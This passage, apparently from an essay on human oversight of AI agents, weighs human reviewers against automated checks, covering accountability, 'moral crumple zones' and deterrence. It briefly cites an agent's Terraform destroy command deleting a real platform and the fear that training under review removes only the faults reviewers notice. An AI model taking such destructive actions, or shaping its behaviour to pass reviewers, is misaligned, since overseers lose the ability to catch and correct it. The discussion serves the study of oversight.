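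A reviewer can find a false premise only with evidence that would look different if the premise were false. The lead researcher in the fruit fly laboratory plots the positions of a fly's left and right front legs over time. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so if the two lines don't alternate, something is wrong with the data, whatever the agent reports. The check still misses some errors, because the lines would alternate even if every label were one frame off. Grigorev could have had Terraform list everything the "destroy" command would delete, and the list would have included his real platform.

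### The case for keeping human reviewers

People can also supply independent evidence from memory. They know what the work is for, who will use it, and much else they never thought to put in the instructions. An automated check lacks this information unless someone provides it. Sterz and colleagues mention the hope that people are better than machines at judging unusual cases, and the overrides in Allegheny County give that hope some support.

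But this knowledge helps only if something brings it to mind, and a request for approval often doesn't. In the aquarium study, nobody discovered the assumption about residency by reading the trace, but one participant learned of it because the agent asked. Specific questions during the work therefore seem a better way to use people's knowledge than a general request for approval at the end. They can't replace review, though, because an agent can ask only about gaps it has detected.

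Another argument for human review is that someone should be accountable for the result. Sterz and colleagues expect that people who have to justify their conduct will often be more attentive. But accountability can also discourage people from overriding a system if they would have to explain the override in a report and can't think of a good reason to give.

It is also unclear what reviewers can fairly be held responsible for. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible only if they have enough power, knowledge and self-control. By that standard, clicking "approve" doesn't make reviewers responsible for a false assumption they had no way to discover. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. Passi and Singh warn that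 users can become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for failures that others shaped. Reviewers can reasonably be held accountable for approving a plainly bad action, but accountability for hidden assumptions belongs more with the people who chose the agent, set its permissions and decided how much time reviewers would get. Green proposes something similar for governments.

Human review might also act as a deterrent. Developers who know that customers inspect an agent's work have a reason to be careful, and employees may hesitate to give an agent an improper task if a colleague will see it. Anthropic's testers blocked the dangerous command about one time in seven, and even that chance of discovery can deter people if the penalty is large enough.

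But deterrence works only on faults that someone knows about and could choose to avoid. Nobody decides to rely on a premise they don't know about, so fear of discovery can at most make developers test more widely. And if training works as Mitchell and colleagues fear, pressure from reviewers will remove only the faults that reviewers notice.
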